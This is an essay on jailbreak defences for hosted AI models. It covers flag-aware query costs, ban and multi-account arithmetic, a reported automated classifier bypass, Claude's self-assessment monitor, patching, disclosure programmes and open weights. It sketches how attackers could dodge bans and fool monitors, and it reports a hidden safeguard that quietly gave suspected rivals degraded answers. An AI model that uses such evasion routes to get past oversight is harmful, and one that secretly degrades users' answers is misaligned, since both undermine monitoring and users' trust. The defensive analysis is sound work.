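Researchers usually measure a black-box attack by its total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong measure for a security system, because a flagged query can cost the attacker an account while an unflagged one costs almost nothing. They propose

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

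where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the system flags, c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag.

Existing attacks did poorly by this measure. The system would have flagged at least half of the queries in every attack the researchers examined. One attack needed only 328 queries, but 244 of them would have raised flags. The researchers redesigned several attacks to rely more on queries that looked harmless, which cut the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. They also evaded a commercial detector of sexual images with 2.2 times fewer flags than the original attack.

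One attack, redesigned to trigger fewer flags, reduced them by a factor of at most 1.8 but needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries. The redesign makes sense only if a flag hurts the attacker about a thousand times as much as an ordinary query. A test that reports only total queries would make the redesigned attack look far worse than the original, even though it might do better against a company that bans accounts quickly.

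### Bans and extra accounts

Suppose that each try at a jailbreak has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, and that the company flags every failure and bans the account after ten flags. An attacker with one account gets ten tries, so the chance of success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%,

compared with about 95% for an attacker who can make 300 tries. But the attacker can get those 300 tries back by opening 30 accounts.

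The attacker does better still if some failures go unnoticed. If p is the chance of success per try and f is the share of failures that the company flags, the chance of succeeding before the tenth flag is

1 − [(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)]¹⁰.

The fraction in square brackets is the chance that the next flag comes before the first success. Failures that the company doesn't flag don't affect the calculation because they have no consequences for the attacker. The table gives the chance of at least one success when p is 1%.

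| Share of failures flagged | 1 account | 7 accounts | 30 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 51% | 95% |
| 50% | 18% | 75% | over 99% |
| 10% | 62% | over 99% | over 99% |

How well a ban works therefore depends on how reliably the company notices failed attempts and how hard it makes new accounts to get. If the company flags every failed attempt and uses payment cards or phone numbers to limit the attacker to five accounts, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 40%.

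False alarms would also push busy customers over a fixed limit on flagged requests. The company can instead measure what proportion of each customer's requests are flagged, but an attacker can then lower that proportion by sending more harmless requests.

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had got past classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. The attack took about $330 and 660,000 queries for one and $210 and 800,000 queries for the other, using accounts exempt from bans. Bans could have made it much more expensive. If half of the 660,000 queries had been flagged, each account had been banned after ten flags, and each new account had cost $1, the attacker would have needed 33,000 accounts and more than $33,000. A well-funded group could pay that, but it might struggle to open so many accounts without anyone noticing a pattern.

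The dollar figures also leave out months of research. A researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. But bans raise the cost of finding a jailbreak much more than the cost of using one. Someone who has a working universal jailbreak can open a new account and may raise few or no flags.

UK AISI recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because a better classifier for single messages may not be enough. Such monitoring needs records, but some business customers require Anthropic to keep none. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November the company began a public test of a tool that detects misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

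### Noticing misuse after the answer

Anthropic also uses Claude itself as a monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has been running since June. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction asking it to assess the conversation. Claude then records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and the reasons for its assessment. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (凤凰网, 2026), an article about the work on a Chinese news site, puts the extra computation at under 2%.

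Claude Fable 5's self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of those the classifier had marked as high priority, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so a conversation that fooled both would not count as a miss. 凤凰网 reports that a stronger model also wrote the assessments Claude learned from, and that Claude can inherit that model's blind spots. But Claude didn't only memorize examples, since it still caught at least 80% of fraud cases when the researchers removed all examples of fraud from the training data.

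Self-assessment was much less effective at blocking attacks immediately, reducing the attack success rate only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 explains that blocked attackers can tell what triggered the block and try something else. Anthropic therefore keeps the result from the user. Each night, the system groups the flags by organization and sends accounts with many serious flags to the safety team.

Grouping flags by customer makes a 1% false-positive rate much easier to tolerate. If a customer has 100 harmless conversations in a day and the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more false flags is less than one in ten million. If the system catches 78% of harmful conversations, a customer with 100 of them would get about 78 flags. In practice, though, false flags will cluster among customers who work in sensitive fields. Grouping also does little against someone who needs only two or three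 answers, or who spreads the work over many organizations.

The system's reported catches were operations that kept running long enough for a nightly review to interrupt them. It led Anthropic to a single business customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and in September to a group automating romance and investment scams. An attacker who needs one set of instructions for a weapon could save it before anyone reads the flag, just as GAO's investigators had finished their test before one company suspended their account.

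The 54% result is the closest to an adaptive test, but it applies to blocking, which Anthropic decided against. Neither the 78% nor the 94% measures how well the hidden version would work against people who know about it and word their requests accordingly. These people would get little feedback until they were banned. But a jailbreak that gets Claude to treat a request as innocent might also get it to describe the request as innocent in its assessment. Anthropic could test this by giving red-teamers ordinary accounts and measuring how much harmful help they get before the safety team stops them.

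When Anthropic finds misuse, it disrupts the operation, uses what it learned to improve its safeguards and sometimes shares intelligence with the authorities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives examples from December 2025 to August 2026. The company chose the most notable cases it had detected, so they can't show what share of misuse it catches.

### Repairing a known bypass

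A company that has seen a jailbreak can retrain its classifiers to stop it. In 2024, Alwin Peng and colleagues proposed doing this quickly by having a language model write many variations of each newly observed jailbreak and training a classifier on them. They reported large improvements after seeing only one example of each type of jailbreak. They tested the classifier on unfamiliar variations but did not adapt them to the retrained classifier. By May 2025, Anthropic's safeguards plan listed rapid response, live classifiers, offline monitoring and a bounty programme.

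The benefit of patching jailbreaks depends on how quickly a company notices them. If attackers find a new jailbreak every T days, and the company needs D days to discover and fix each one, some jailbreak works D/T of the time, provided D is less than T. With T at 30 days, a three-day response leaves the model exposed 10% of the time, and a 20-day response two-thirds of the time. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private and uses it sparingly may go unnoticed for much longer than one who posts it on a forum.

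Outsiders can shorten D by reporting what they find. Software companies already use vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher privately tells the vendor about a flaw and allows time for a repair. UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), considers how far this procedure suits AI safeguards. Professional Security reports that the two bodies drew up principles for disclosure programmes and for bounty programmes, which pay for safeguard bypasses. They built on the NCSC's existing disclosure guidance and on AISI's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they hoped such programmes would keep safeguards effective after a model's release.

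*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% gave researchers no way to report a flaw. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to tell them.

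A repaired safeguard needs a new test, because the fix may block only the reported technique. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how Anthropic patched several weaknesses that government testers had found. After one universal jailbreak, the company decided that patching that technique wasn't enough and made a deeper change to its safeguards. AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI about the February attack before publishing it, and both companies developed countermeasures. AISI is still working with them on further tests, but its announcement gives no success rate against the repaired systems. A bounty programme could make such re-tests routine by paying the person who reported a bypass to attack the repaired version too.

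### What should stay hidden?

Fable 5 had a hidden safeguard that targeted people whom Anthropic suspected of building competing AI models. According to LeoDex, the model gave them worse answers without telling them, whereas users were told when its biology and cybersecurity safeguards sent a request to a weaker model. After users objected, Anthropic made the hidden safeguard visible and promised to send flagged requests openly to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

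Hiding the safeguard improved security because an attacker who can't tell a blocked attempt from a successful one can't easily improve the next attempt. But a company building a rival model can compare Fable 5's answers with known results and may notice the drop in quality. Once somebody notices, the benefit is lost against every attacker, which is the danger Kerckhoffs's principle is meant to avoid. A researcher flagged by mistake also gets poor answers, has no reason to distrust them and doesn't know to appeal.

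Self-assessment uses a kind of secrecy that is easier to defend. Anthropic has disclosed that the system exists and hides only the verdict on each conversation from the user. The flag doesn't change the answer, so a false alarm does harm only if it leads to a wrong decision about the account. Verdicts are also easier to keep secret than a design, because a leak about one conversation reveals little about the next. Chen and colleagues' delayed bans work on the same principle.

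### When the attacker has the model

None of this helps much once a developer publishes a model's weights. The attacker again has a private copy, as with an installed antivirus product, and the developer sees no queries, collects no flags and has no account to ban. The limit of ten failures in the calculation above no longer applies. The attacker can also remove the trained refusals instead of looking for a jailbreak.

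In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) said open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. That ratio understates the difference in lasting damage. A jailbreak for a hosted model may stop working after the next update, but a copy of an open-weight model with its refusals removed keeps working, and its owner can share it with people who couldn't have made it.

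Disclosure also loses most of its value for open-weight models. An antivirus vendor can usually send customers an update, and most of them want it. A developer can publish a safer version of an open-weight model, but a person who wants harmful help will keep the old one. The developer may still learn something useful for the next release. A cloud provider could also notice an attacker who rents computers to run a large model, but not one who owns suitable hardware.

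A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to do most of its defensive work beforehand, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or deciding not to release the weights after all. It also has to test the model before release, and a realistic test lets the attacker retrain the model, disable any separate classifiers and make as many private attempts as the hardware allows. A company that offers the same model through its own service can ban users there, but they can download the weights and continue their attacks.
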